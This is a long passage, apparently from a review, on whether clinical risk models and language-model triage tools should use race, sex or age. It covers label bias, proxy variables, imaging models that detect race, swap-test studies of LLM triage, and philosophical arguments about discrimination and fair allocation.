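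Ordinary monitoring can miss a harmful feedback loop. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured accuracy after doctors start using it and still harm patients, while a fall in its AUC can mean it is helping them. Hospitals can learn more by randomly assigning some wards or sites to use the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those elsewhere, though such trials are slow and expensive.

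### Telling a correction from a copy

In the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues, race helped correct for an unreliable input, family history. The label was cancer, drawn from registries, death records and follow-up surveys. The researchers warn that a race adjustment may not help if the label is biased. The success rate for vaginal birth after a cesarean may be such a label, because it depends partly on when doctors decide to operate.

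Many labels reflect both real need and unequal care, so what matters is the proportion. A theorem by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues leads to a simple rule. Take patients from two groups whose other inputs are the same. Let r be the difference between the groups in the recorded outcome, d the difference in true need, and q the share of patients in one of the groups. Adding group to the model changes its average squared error, measured against need, by

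q × (1 − q) × r × (r − 2d)

If r is positive, this is negative only when d is more than half of r. So adding the attribute reduces total error if more than half of the recorded gap is real, and increases it if less than half is. In the Boston data, race accounts for a gap of about 5 points between White and Black patients, so adding race would improve predictions of need only if more than about 2.5 of those points reflect real differences in need. The rule is about total error across all patients, so one group's predictions can get worse while the total improves.

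To estimate d, a developer needs a measure of health that doesn't depend on the decision. The best option is to measure the true outcome directly, as the diabetes survey did with blood tests and kidney researchers did with an injected tracer. A sample of patients may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which used 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify cost as the biased label in the Obermeyer data.

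Otherwise, developers can compare later outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk. For emergency admissions, they could compare deaths in the weeks after doctors sent patients home. If Black patients died more often than White patients with the same predicted risk, doctors were probably admitting too few Black patients. Return visits are more common than deaths, so they give more data, but they depend on who can get back to the hospital. A race term that contradicts other evidence about a group's health, like the one in the heart-failure score, is a reason to run these comparisons before using the model.

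Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for checking models than for making predictions. Such a check works only if the label is sound. The spending algorithm was well calibrated by race when measured against cost, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved it. Its bias appeared when researchers compared its scores with blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of chronic illnesses.

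## Does leaving an attribute out keep it out?

Leaving an attribute out of a model does not keep it out if the other inputs reveal it. A model trained without race predicts the average outcome among patients with similar records. If nearly all of those patients belong to one racial group, the prediction is close to that group's risk. Write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome (1 if the patient falls ill, 0 if not) and g for the group. A model that fits the data perfectly without the attribute predicts

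E[Y|X] = Σ P(g|X) × E[Y|X, g]

where the sum runs over the groups. E[Y|X, g] is the risk for patients in group g with inputs X, which is what a model with the attribute would predict. P(g|X) is the share of patients with those inputs who belong to group g. Developers don't have to calculate that share, because it enters automatically when they fit the model to the outcomes.

Groups A and B from earlier have 1,000 people each and risks of 4% and 8%. Suppose the record contains a yes-or-no input that is unrelated to the disease within either group, but "yes" is more common in group B. The table shows what a model that uses this input but not group would predict.

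| Share of people whose answer matches their group | Prediction for "yes" | Prediction for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 70% | 6.8% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 99% | 7.96% | 4.04% |

In the last row, the predictions are almost the same as those of a model that includes group. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 7.5%, they treat the "yes" patients once the input matches the group for 87.5% of people. At 90%, they treat 900 people from group B and 100 from group A, whose risk is only 4%. They don't treat the 100 people in group B who answered "no", although their risk is 8%. So the model still sorts people by group, but it misclassifies those whose answer is not typical of their group.

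Few records contain a single input that reveals a patient's group, but many weak clues together can. If 15 independent inputs each point to the right group 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 95% of the time. Real inputs carry some of the same information, so it would take more of them to reach that accuracy, but an electronic record can hold hundreds of variables and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels.

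### What images, tracings and vital signs reveal

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from scans, where most radiologists had assumed it was not visible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, and the networks also performed well on images from other hospitals. If two groups are the same size and the scores in each follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.95 means the network classifies about 88% of patients correctly, close to the 90% row of the table.

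Nobody has fully explained how the networks do this. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61. A model with age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing bone density from the images barely changed how well the networks predicted race. In most cases they did almost as well with one-ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, so a developer who wanted to remove race from an X-ray would not know which part to remove.

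The result may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and generalized poorly. The experiments suggest that the networks relied on other characteristics that happened to differ between the racial groups, rather than on race itself. This matters less for a risk model, since any characteristic that differs between groups raises P(g|X).

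Electrocardiograms also reveal age and sex. Barros, German Mesner and colleagues (2024) predicted both with four different models in *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*. The evidence on race is less direct. Kaur and colleagues cite several harmless patterns in the tracing that differ between Black and White patients, such as a flatter ST segment (part of the wave after each heartbeat) in young Black women. A network could use these patterns to identify race, but they don't show how well it would do so.

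Even four vital signs carry some information about race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, used heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level to tell 844 Black intensive care patients from 844 White ones matched on age, sex, diagnosis and severity of illness, with an AUC of 0.74. Much of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures oxygen with light and is affected by skin color. With oximeter readings in place of blood pressure the AUC was 0.72, and with oxygen measured from an artery it was 0.60. Median oxygen was 99% for Black patients and 98% for White patients by oximeter, but 97.6% and 97.4% from the artery. A model could use this information about race to correct the oximeter's error, or to reproduce unequal treatment if the label contains any.

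### Having the information and using it

A model can encode race without using it to detect disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital for *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They then froze the networks' internal features and measured how well those features predicted age, sex and race. Networks that encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in the share of ill patients they missed. The correlation was 0.82 for age in networks that label X-rays as normal, 0.71 for race in networks that detect fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex in networks that detect a collapsed lung. Some gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

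Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks use demographic shortcuts, correlations that hold in the data but have no clinical basis. The error gaps are weak evidence for that, especially for age. Ladin and colleagues showed in a simulation that a perfectly calibrated model catches a larger share of cases in a group with more disease. A network that infers age accurately and uses it correctly will therefore miss a larger share of cases among the young, who have less disease, than among the old.

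*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, August 2026) found that racial gaps come from the decision threshold and not from the ranking. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. No model's AUC, which measures ranking, differed significantly between racial groups. But false positive rates differed significantly for 107 models at one hospital, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models at the other, with a median gap of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

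A model would produce this pattern if it added roughly the same amount to the score of everyone in a group, because that leaves the ranking within the group unchanged. A proxy for race could cause such a shift, but so could a real difference in how ill the patients were. The gaps persisted when the researchers balanced the training images by race, and even when they used features from a network with random weights. Changing how a network learns from images in general therefore seems unlikely to remove the gaps.

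The matched comparison in *Shortcut or Overlap?* is a better test of whether a model uses a shortcut, although it covered only age and sex. The paper also found that a shortcut can get stronger without any change in accuracy. The researcher further trained an eye model on a small set of glaucoma photographs in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. The AUC stayed the same, but the link between the glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes nearly doubled, which a hospital monitoring only the AUC would not notice.

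### Removing the information, at home and elsewhere

Developers can try to train a network so that its features don't reveal the patient's group. In one method, a second network predicts the group from the first network's features, and training penalizes the first network whenever the prediction is correct. Yang and colleagues found that this and similar methods worked on new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. When standard networks were used to detect enlarged hearts, the rate of missed cases differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The best alternatives closed this gap with a similar AUC. However, among the networks that label X-rays as normal, those with smaller error gaps between groups had larger gaps in calibration (correlation −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race).

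These gains did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. A network's AUC in Boston predicted its AUC elsewhere well, but its fairness gap in Boston often did not predict its gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the correlation between the two gaps was negative in five and weak in three. In a separate test, a network trained at Stanford missed illness about equally often in women and men there. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men.

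Yang and colleagues found that choosing the networks that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing those with the smallest gaps on data from the training hospitals. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which is far too small to come from the 42 settings they compared. It probably reflects the 1,000 random resamples they drew from those settings, so it greatly overstates the certainty. The evidence for race is even more limited, because only two of their six X-ray datasets recorded it.

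*Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 paper, reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and improved fairness. *Shortcut or Overlap?* tested a mathematical method that erases an attribute from a model's features so that no weighted sum of them can recover it. A small neural network could still predict age from the remaining features, so a developer who checked only with a weighted sum would wrongly conclude that age was gone.

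### Proxies that stand in for a group and proxies that reflect a cause

Removing every input that correlates with race would leave a risk model with little clinical data, since blood pressure, smoking and kidney function all differ between racial groups. In a 2020 article, the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defined proxy discrimination more narrowly than the use of any correlated input. Under their definition, a neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group and be useful to the organization that uses it at least partly because of its link to that group. The discrimination need not be intentional. An AI system that searches for whatever predicts the outcome will find such proxies by itself.

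The yes-or-no input in the table is a pure stand-in, because it predicts illness only by revealing the group. Suppose the input is instead smoking, which reflects a cause, and that 10% of smokers and 2% of nonsmokers fall ill in both groups. If 25% of group A and 75% of group B smoke, the groups again have average risks of 4% and 8%, and smoking matches group for 75% of people. But the model now gives smokers a risk of 10% in either group, and adding group to the model would not change its predictions. Unlike the stand-in, smoking predicts illness among people of the same group.

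Most real inputs are a mixture, and a developer can separate the parts by using group during training. The developer fits a model that includes group, then calculates each patient's risk under every group and averages the results, weighting them by the same group shares for everyone instead of by P(g|X). In the example, smokers still get 10% and nonsmokers 2%, but everyone who had the stand-in gets 6%. Whether this helps depends on why the groups differ. If group B is really at higher risk, the averaged model underestimates its risk again, and doctors treat nobody in it. If the difference comes from a biased label, as in the emergency department example, averaging keeps much of the bias out of the predictions, but it can't correct a label that is biased overall, like health spending.

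The definition's reference to harm also matters in medicine. In the study by Zink and colleagues, using race in the prediction sent more Black patients to cancer screening. An input that had the same effect by revealing race would not obviously harm them.

An input can also disadvantage a group without being a proxy for it. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that White patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive by ambulance. An AI model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity will therefore rate White patients as more urgent, on average, than equally ill Black patients. If ambulance patients are sicker within both groups, the input is useful for a reason unrelated to race, so using it is not proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. The burden on Black patients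 is the same whether or not the definition applies.

Zhang tested 32 details of this kind by adding a sentence about each to emergency cases and having GPT-4o mini, a small language model, rate their urgency. Three-quarters of the details shifted the ratings significantly. This probably overstates the problem, because many of the sentences contained medical information. The one on ambulances said the patient had been delayed in finding transport, and others mentioned daily smoking or a recent hospital stay.

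### Changing only the patient's race or sex

Language models read clinical notes, which usually state the patient's age and sex and sometimes race. To test whether a stated attribute affects a model's answers, researchers write two versions of a case that differ only in that attribute and compare the answers. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. LGBTQIA+ patients got mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as others.

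Hospitals may soon use teams of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding, on the theory that a group corrects its members' errors. Wang, Wang and Yang tested this in October 2026 on 120 real emergency cases from Boston (*Disparity Laundering*, 2026). For each of five models, they built teams of five identical agents and connected the agents in four ways. These ranged from a shared discussion that every agent could read to a chain in which each agent read only the previous agent's response. The teams rated each case's urgency on the standard five-level scale.

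Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" changed the rating in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on the model. That rate alone is weak evidence that race affected the ratings, because language models often give different answers to an identical question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of six models in which this happened in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated runs. But random changes would go equally often in both directions, and 462 of the 574 changes rated the Black patient as more urgent.

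All 20 teams also rated the Black version as more urgent on average. The gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, so even the largest is equivalent to rating about 7 in every 100 Black patients one level more urgent. Each team ran three times, and the Black version was rated more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. The claim that every model has a team design that amplifies the gap is weaker, since it rests on differences of a few hundredths of a level and, in one case, on no difference.

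When Wang and colleagues deleted every racial term from the material that the team of agents used for its final decision, the gap hardly changed, because the agents had already given the Black patient more urgent ratings, and those ratings remained as a proxy for race. Telling agents to correct their own bias widened the gap in 17 of 20 teams. Removing race before the first agent saw the case necessarily eliminated the gap, and the ratings were about as accurate as before. This worked because the researchers wrote the cases from a few structured fields, whereas a real note would contain other clues to race.

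It is hard to say whether the extra urgency was a mistake, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy against the nurses' original ratings, which may have been too low for Black patients. They argue that the shift is harmful either way, because care should depend on what a patient needs and emergency departments have limited capacity.

The pain study by Young and Matthews found no such pattern. They gave 17 models cases of acute and chronic pain, varying the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. In the larger of their two experiments, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Every difference in rated pain was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less precise. The smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a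 gap as small as the one in the triage study. Answers varied far more with the choice of model than with the patient's identity. The same White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

Sex had a clearer effect in an earlier study by the same researchers. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) changed the sex and first name in 9,346 emergency cases and gave both versions to five models. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% of pairs for the most stable model and 43.8% for the least. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, while two other models treated them almost equally. DeepSeek's ratings were still about equally well calibrated against hospital admissions for women and men, so a calibration check alone would have missed the difference.

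Removing name, age and sex cut the share of changed ratings in Gemini 3 Flash from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the rate at which its answers changed by chance. It also eliminated DeepSeek's tilt against women, though a smaller tilt returned when the researchers put age back in. They attribute it to age, but a patient's age is presumably the same in both versions, so age alone can't explain a difference between them. Some trace of sex may have remained in the text, or the result may be noise.

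### Checking a model for an attribute it doesn't use

A swap test works without any record of patients' race, but it detects only the effect of the words that researchers change. It would not have revealed that ambulance arrival favors White patients. To find that, an auditor has to compare predictions with outcomes in each racial group, which requires knowing each patient's race.

Missing data already limits such checks. Only two of the six chest X-ray collections that Lotfinia and colleagues used record race, so nobody can repeat their main result on the other four. Sometimes an audit needs several attributes together. The heart failure model that Kaur and colleagues studied had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.79 in every racial group. But among patients aged 40 and under, the AUC was 0.69 for Black patients and at least 0.80 for the others. An auditor who had data on race but not age would miss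 this gap.

Guessing which inputs are proxies is unreliable. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a tool for tracing gaps between groups to proxies, using artificial patient records in which they knew how each gap arose. The tool was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they pointed it at the wrong columns, it missed all 48 gaps that came from proxies, and its output gave no sign of the failure.

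Correcting a model also requires the attribute, although not always at the same stage. Averaging over groups uses race only while the developer builds the model, so a doctor never has to enter it. Using a separate threshold for each racial group is simpler, and it narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 of Roy and colleagues' test runs. But the hospital has to look up each patient's race to know which threshold applies, so the decision depends on race even if the model doesn't use it as an input.

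## What are the moral objections to treating patients by group, and how are they answered?

Many people object to race-aware models even when the predictions are accurate, and some object to judging any patient by group membership. Their reasons include the effect on how doctors think about race and the insult a patient may feel. Training a model on a better label can stop it from learning past bias, but does not answer any of these objections.

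### Race as a social category

Vyas and colleagues argue that race adjustments present the effects of inequality as facts about bodies. American medical records generally use five races and two ethnicities. People differ genetically more within these groups than between them, so the categories are a poor guide to anyone's genes. Vyas and colleagues think health differences between the groups mostly reflect racism, or "the experience of being black in America rather than being black itself". A formula that adds or subtracts points for race leaves out this cause, so doctors who use it may come to see a disparity as a fixed trait of Black patients rather than a correctable injustice.

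Developers' choice of inputs gives some support to this suspicion. In the research behind the old calculator for vaginal birth after a cesarean, marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success, but the developers left them out and kept race and ethnicity. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator puts the risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation at 0.492% for a White patient and 0.586% for a Black one. The society acknowledges that it does not know what causes the difference.

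Vyas and colleagues do not want doctors to ignore race, because researchers need it to detect disparities. They propose asking whether robust evidence supports any race adjustment, whether it has a plausible causal mechanism, and whether it would relieve health inequities or make them worse. A lack of evidence is enough to reject some adjustments. The STONE score, which predicts kidney stones, gives 3 of its 13 points to patients who are not Black, but a test on new patients found that race did not predict stones.

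One reply is that race is social, but that this is no reason to leave it out, because social conditions cause disease too. If racism raises Black women's risk of advanced breast cancer, a model without race underestimates the harm that racism has done to them. Poverty is also a social condition, and its inclusion in PREVENT's deprivation score has caused much less controversy. Doctors also don't usually require a known mechanism before they use a predictor. They used family history to predict disease long before anyone could identify the genes involved.

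Vyas and colleagues also call it "exceedingly unlikely" that genetic differences would justify a race adjustment. That seems too strong for creatinine, given the variant near GATM. But many Black patients do not carry the variant, so it is a better reason to test for the variant than to adjust by race.

The question about inequity is hard to answer because a lower risk score does not always harm the patient. UTICalc used to give Black children a lower risk of urinary infection, which Vyas and colleagues feared would deter doctors from testing them. But the test usually requires a catheter, and a child whose true risk is below the testing threshold is better off without one. Similarly, dropping the race adjustment for lung function helps Black patients get disability payments but may deny some of them cancer surgery.

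These replies leave two parts of the objection unanswered. The first is that the categories do not fit many people. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a pregnant woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as Black and Hispanic should have had both deductions in the old cesarean calculator. FRAX, a fracture calculator, had no American estimate for Native American or multiracial patients. The second part is the claim that race adjustments teach doctors to believe in innate racial differences, which experiments with doctors could test. Coots and colleagues, who favor judging models by their results, list reinforcing such beliefs as a possible harm of unknown size.

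### The claim to be treated as an individual

*Differences That Make a Difference* describes an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children but faces an employer that expects women to do so. She may say, "Don't judge me by my group!" A patient could make the same complaint about a risk model.

The usual reply is that every prediction generalizes from groups. PREVENT's estimate of 10.7% for a 70-year-old woman comes from other people's records, and leaving out her age would not make it more personal, because she would then be compared with a larger and less similar group. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, also points out that statistical discrimination need not rest on false beliefs or objectionable attitudes. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, gives the example of a child who loses her mother in a grocery store and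 asks a person in uniform for help. The child does nothing wrong in judging a stranger by group, so the objection must be narrower than a ban on judging people that way.

The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed a narrower version, in which treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information about them that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. By this definition, a doctor who ignores race when it helps to predict illness fails to treat the patient as an individual. The definition supports the argument from more information, but it is hard to see why anyone would feel insulted by a breach of it, since a careless weather forecaster also ignores relevant information without insulting anyone.

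The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, separates two meanings of treating someone as an individual. The first is deciding case by case, as a football manager does when planning each player's training separately. This often gives better decisions, but it has nothing to do with respect for persons, since a city could do the same for dogs by testing each animal instead of banning breeds. The second is a kind of respect that only people can claim. Eidelson cites a woman who wished that her doctor had treated her as an individual "and not as my weight", a complaint that a more precise weight category would not have resolved.

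Eidelson argues that people are individuals in this second sense because they are autonomous, meaning that they can shape their own lives. To respect a person's autonomy, a decision-maker must give reasonable weight to available evidence of the choices by which the person has shaped her life, and must not treat her future choices as already settled. Neither requirement means ignoring a true and relevant fact. Considering race therefore need not be disrespectful if the decision-maker also weighs the person's own history, though considering only race can be.

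Eidelson goes further and argues that respect can require attention to race. If bias has distorted the evidence about a person, someone who ignores race will misread it. Eidelson's example is college admissions, but the colorectal cancer study by Zink and colleagues is a medical parallel, because a model without race gave reports of family history the wrong weight in both racial groups.

Patients get less protection from this account than they might expect, because most risk models do not predict choices. A kidney's filtering rate, for example, does not express a patient's character. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They doubt that treating people as individuals is a matter of respecting their autonomy, since locking people up violates their autonomy without necessarily disregarding their individuality.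 They think it means recognizing people as agents, who act on their own beliefs and intentions. On either account, the objection is strongest when a model or a doctor predicts behavior. A doctor who assumes from a patient's race that he won't take his pills, without checking whether he has collected his prescriptions, wrongs him in a way that a kidney equation does not.

Beeghly thinks that neither Lippert-Rasmussen's definition nor Eidelson's explains everything that is wrong with stereotyping. She imagines a man raised in a closed sect who sees gay protesters from a bus and takes them for pedophiles. He may be using all the information available to him, but he still wrongs them. Even so, the "reasonably available" standard matters in medical practice. If a cystatin C test shows what a race term only approximates, a hospital that keeps the race term is saving money by treating the patient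 as an average member of a group. How much a patient can ask the hospital to spend depends on the stakes, and an extra blood test is a modest request when the result affects a place on the transplant list.

### Classifications that demean

The American law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that some distinctions are wrong because they demean people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether a distinction demeans depends on what it expresses in a particular society, not on its accuracy, the intentions behind it or whether anyone feels hurt. A principal who seats Black pupils on one side of a hall and White pupils on the other demeans the Black pupils because of the history of segregation. Seating pupils by surname is just as arbitrary but demeans nobody.

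If Hellman is right, an accurate race adjustment could still be morally wrong. The spirometer is the most troubling case because it was used to defend slavery. Inviting Black smokers to cancer screening at a lower age also classifies by race, but it hardly seems to rank them below anyone. Her test therefore has to be applied to each use of race separately, and people will disagree about what a given use expresses.

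Eidelson's distinction between two kinds of disrespect makes this objection easier to answer. Some acts, such as killing someone for convenience, are disrespectful whatever people think of them. Others, such as spitting in someone's direction, are disrespectful only because a society has given them that meaning. Eidelson thinks that decisions based partly on race often belong to the second kind. They are then wrong because they harm people who see them as insults, and that harm can be weighed against the benefits. It may also be better to change the insulting meaning of a valuable practice than to end the practice. A doctor might explain, for example, that a race term stands for the effects of discrimination on health.

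Hellman's account doesn't allow this trade-off, since it holds that a demeaning practice is wrong even if it hurts nobody. The two accounts therefore disagree about a race adjustment that improves care and offends no one because patients don't know about it. Laboratories put many patients in that position when they printed a race-adjusted eGFR without explaining the adjustment. A doctor can't defend the adjustment to patients by saying they haven't noticed it, which is a good reason to follow the GUIDE panel's advice to tell them.

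### Would patients refuse?

There is little evidence on what patients think. In 2023, Insa Schmidt and colleagues published interviews with 23 patients, most of them Black, at a safety-net hospital in Boston. Most did not know that clinical equations had used race, and most rejected the practice. Patients elsewhere may feel differently, and the interviews do not show whether those who objected would turn down a drug prescribed using such an equation.

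In the heart disease example from Coots and colleagues, including race added only about 0.5% to the model's benefit. That gain would disappear if the use of race led 1 in 200 of the people who would benefit from a statin to refuse it, assuming they lost an average benefit. When statins are scarce, including race adds about 15% for Black patients, so about one in eight of those who would benefit would have to refuse before Black patients were worse off as a group.

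Nobody knows whether the real numbers fall above or below these thresholds. Leaving race out could also reduce trust if Black women learned that doing so had made a breast cancer model underestimate their risk. A trial could randomly vary whether doctors tell patients that race affected their estimate, and record who fills the prescription.

### Judging a model by its results

Coots and colleagues take a consequentialist view, in which a model's fairness depends on its effects on people, not on its inputs or on statistics such as its false negative rate. They would weigh the benefits of better decisions against the burdens of unnecessary tests and treatments and the harm of stigma. They acknowledge that this is hard, because the people affected may value the outcomes differently.

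Someone who accepts Hellman's argument will not agree to treat a demeaning classification as one more harm to weigh against the benefits. But including race usually brings only small gains, so the two sides often don't need to settle this. People who object on principle give up little by leaving race out, and a consequentialist needs only a modest estimate of the stigma to agree with them. The disagreement matters most when including race brings large gains, as it can when treatment is rationed.

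Adding up benefits also leaves open which patients should get more when there is not enough for everyone.

### Compensation and reward

The health economist Anirban Basu, in *This One Factor Could Make Or Break How Useful AI Will Be*, answers that question with a theory called equality of opportunity. It divides the causes of people's health into circumstances they can't control, such as their parents' income or exposure to racism, and their own efforts. The theory holds that inequalities caused by circumstances are unfair and society should compensate for them, while those caused by different efforts in the same circumstances are acceptable and society may reward the effort. Basu assumes that race is entirely social and often stands for circumstances.

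Whether a model should use race depends on what the model is for. Suppose two patients with kidney failure have identical records, but one belongs to a group whose circumstances shorten life.

| | Expected survival without a transplant | Expected survival with a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 years | 14 years |
| Patient B | 3 years | 12 years |
| Either patient, if the model omits race | 3.5 years | 13 years |

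Including race in the model helps patient B if the hospital gives the kidney to the patient in greater danger, and hurts B if the hospital gives it to the patient who will live longest with it. The first rule compensates for bad circumstances, and the second rewards expected success. A model without race can't distinguish the two patients, while a model with race predicts that B is in greater danger and that A would live longer with the kidney.

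Basu tested the idea in simulations, some with complete data on people's circumstances and some with gaps. Leaving race out increased inequity in models that diagnose an existing disease and in models that predict the future in order to compensate patients. Including race could increase disparities in models that predict the future in order to reward them. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, Basu adds that reward models probably discriminate even without race. The American rules for allocating kidneys, for example, give the candidates with the longest predicted survival first claim on the best kidneys. The prediction uses age, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis, but not race. However, a patient whose doctor referred him late will have spent more time on dialysis and will score worse.

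The distinction explains why the same person can reasonably want race in one model and not in another. The distinction works less well for diagnostic models, where Basu says that leaving race out makes inequity worse. Basu's example is the kidney equation, where excluding race could increase errors for both Black and other patients. The 2021 equation, which leaves race out, increased errors only for the other patients. The error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, which brings them onto the transplant list sooner. So a less accurate equation can reduce an inequity in access to transplants.

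The theory also requires a distinction between circumstance and effort that medical data rarely support. A man may smoke because he chose to or because everyone around him did, but his record shows only that he smokes. Basu does not count effort that circumstances have shaped, but a model can't separate it from other effort. Basu also leaves open whether other theories of fairness would give different answers.

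### Age and the length of a life

Nobody chooses to be 80, so age is a circumstance in Basu's sense. Many people still think a scarce organ should go to a 30-year-old before an 80-year-old. The best-known defense, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed in the 1980s, is that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a rule that favors the young treats each person differently at different ages but can treat everyone alike over their whole lives.

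Favoring younger patients for a scarce treatment can be defended because the same person is young at one time and old at another. Suppose that of every 1,000 people born, 10 need the treatment at 30 and another 10 need it at 75, and that there is enough for only 10 of them. If treatment gives the younger patients 50 more years each and the older ones 12, favoring the young saves 500 years of life and favoring the old saves 120. Someone who did not know when they would fall ill would choose to favor the young. This defense does not work for a rule that favors one race, because the people it disadvantages never benefit from it. Even for age the defense has limits, since a new rule would burden today's old people, who did not benefit from it when they were young.

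The "fair innings" argument, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in *The Value of Life* (1985), holds that everyone is entitled to a reasonable span of life, perhaps 70 years, and that people who have not reached it have a stronger claim to treatment than people who have. Under this argument, a 30-year-old who would gain only two years from treatment has a strong claim, but she has a weak one if the goal is to save as many years as possible. Men live shorter lives than women on average, and Black Americans live shorter lives than White Americans. If a shorter expected life strengthens a person's claim, a hospital should favor men over women. Few supporters want that, so they need a reason to count the years a person has lived and ignore the average for the person's group.

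The charge of ageism is most serious against measures that count remaining life-years. Suppose a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old need the same ventilator. The younger patient has a 50% chance of surviving with it and would then live another 50 years, while the older has an 80% chance and would live another 12. The older patient is more likely to survive, but the expected gain is 25 years for the younger and 9.6 for the older. Harris objected that people can value the rest of their lives equally, however long that is, so counting years makes an old person's life worth less. Defenders reply that the measure gives a year the same value whoever lives it. The two sides disagree about whether to treat persons or years equally, and data cannot settle that.

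Replacing age with a clinical measurement can shift unfairness to another group, as it did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Italy's society of intensive care doctors advised that hospitals might have to set an age limit for admission to intensive care. The same month NICE, which writes guidelines for the health service in England, told hospitals to assess patients' frailty instead. Frailty is a more direct guide to survival than age, but the scale scores people partly by how much help they need in daily life. Disability groups objected, and within days NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or those with stable long-term disabilities.

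Contempt for old people is wrong even though everyone passes through old age. Sangiuliano's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, *Discrimination*, lists the elderly among the groups whose mistreatment people widely regard as a serious moral wrong. Eidelson's test helps to identify such cases. A doctor who assumes, without asking, that an 85-year-old would not want intensive care ignores her own choices. The doctor can respect those choices by telling her that few people her age survive intensive care and then asking what she wants.

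### Which differences between age, sex and race hold up

Race may be a special case because of its history. The reason can't be that people don't choose their race, since they don't choose their age either, and most don't choose their sex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard accounts limit discrimination to groups that structure social life, so classifying people by toenail length would not usually count. *Relative notions of fairness* notes that race and gender have both shaped access to work, education, credit and housing. Age has shaped some of these too, but people don't spend their whole lives in one age group.

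History is a reason to treat age differently from sex and race, but not to treat sex differently from race. The older kidney equation multiplied the estimate by 1.21 for Black patients and by 0.742 for women. The sex adjustment was at least as large but drew no comparable campaign, probably mainly because women have less muscle on average, which researchers can measure directly, while the causes of the racial gap were in dispute. This is a difference in evidence, and it can vary by disease.

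Whether an adjustment helps or harms a group also matters. The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways, including by subordinating them to others and by leaving them without a basic good. An adjustment that delays Black patients' transplants could do both. The sex term in MELD 3.0, by contrast, raises women's priority for a liver transplant. Some objections to race terms are about which patients they harm, so they don't apply to a race term that sends more Black patients to cancer screening. Hellman's objection might still apply, depending on what people take the term to mean.

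Race is also much harder to record accurately than age. Sex falls in between, since a record of male or female may not describe the body of a transgender patient who takes hormones.

Finally, the more useful an attribute is, the stronger an objection must be to justify leaving it out. Most heart disease models would be of little use without age, so only a very strong objection would justify removing it. Race adds so little to most shared decisions that a much weaker objection is enough. The arguments for and against using race are most evenly balanced in rationing, where race can add the most benefit and can also determine who goes without treatment.

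## What does the law allow?

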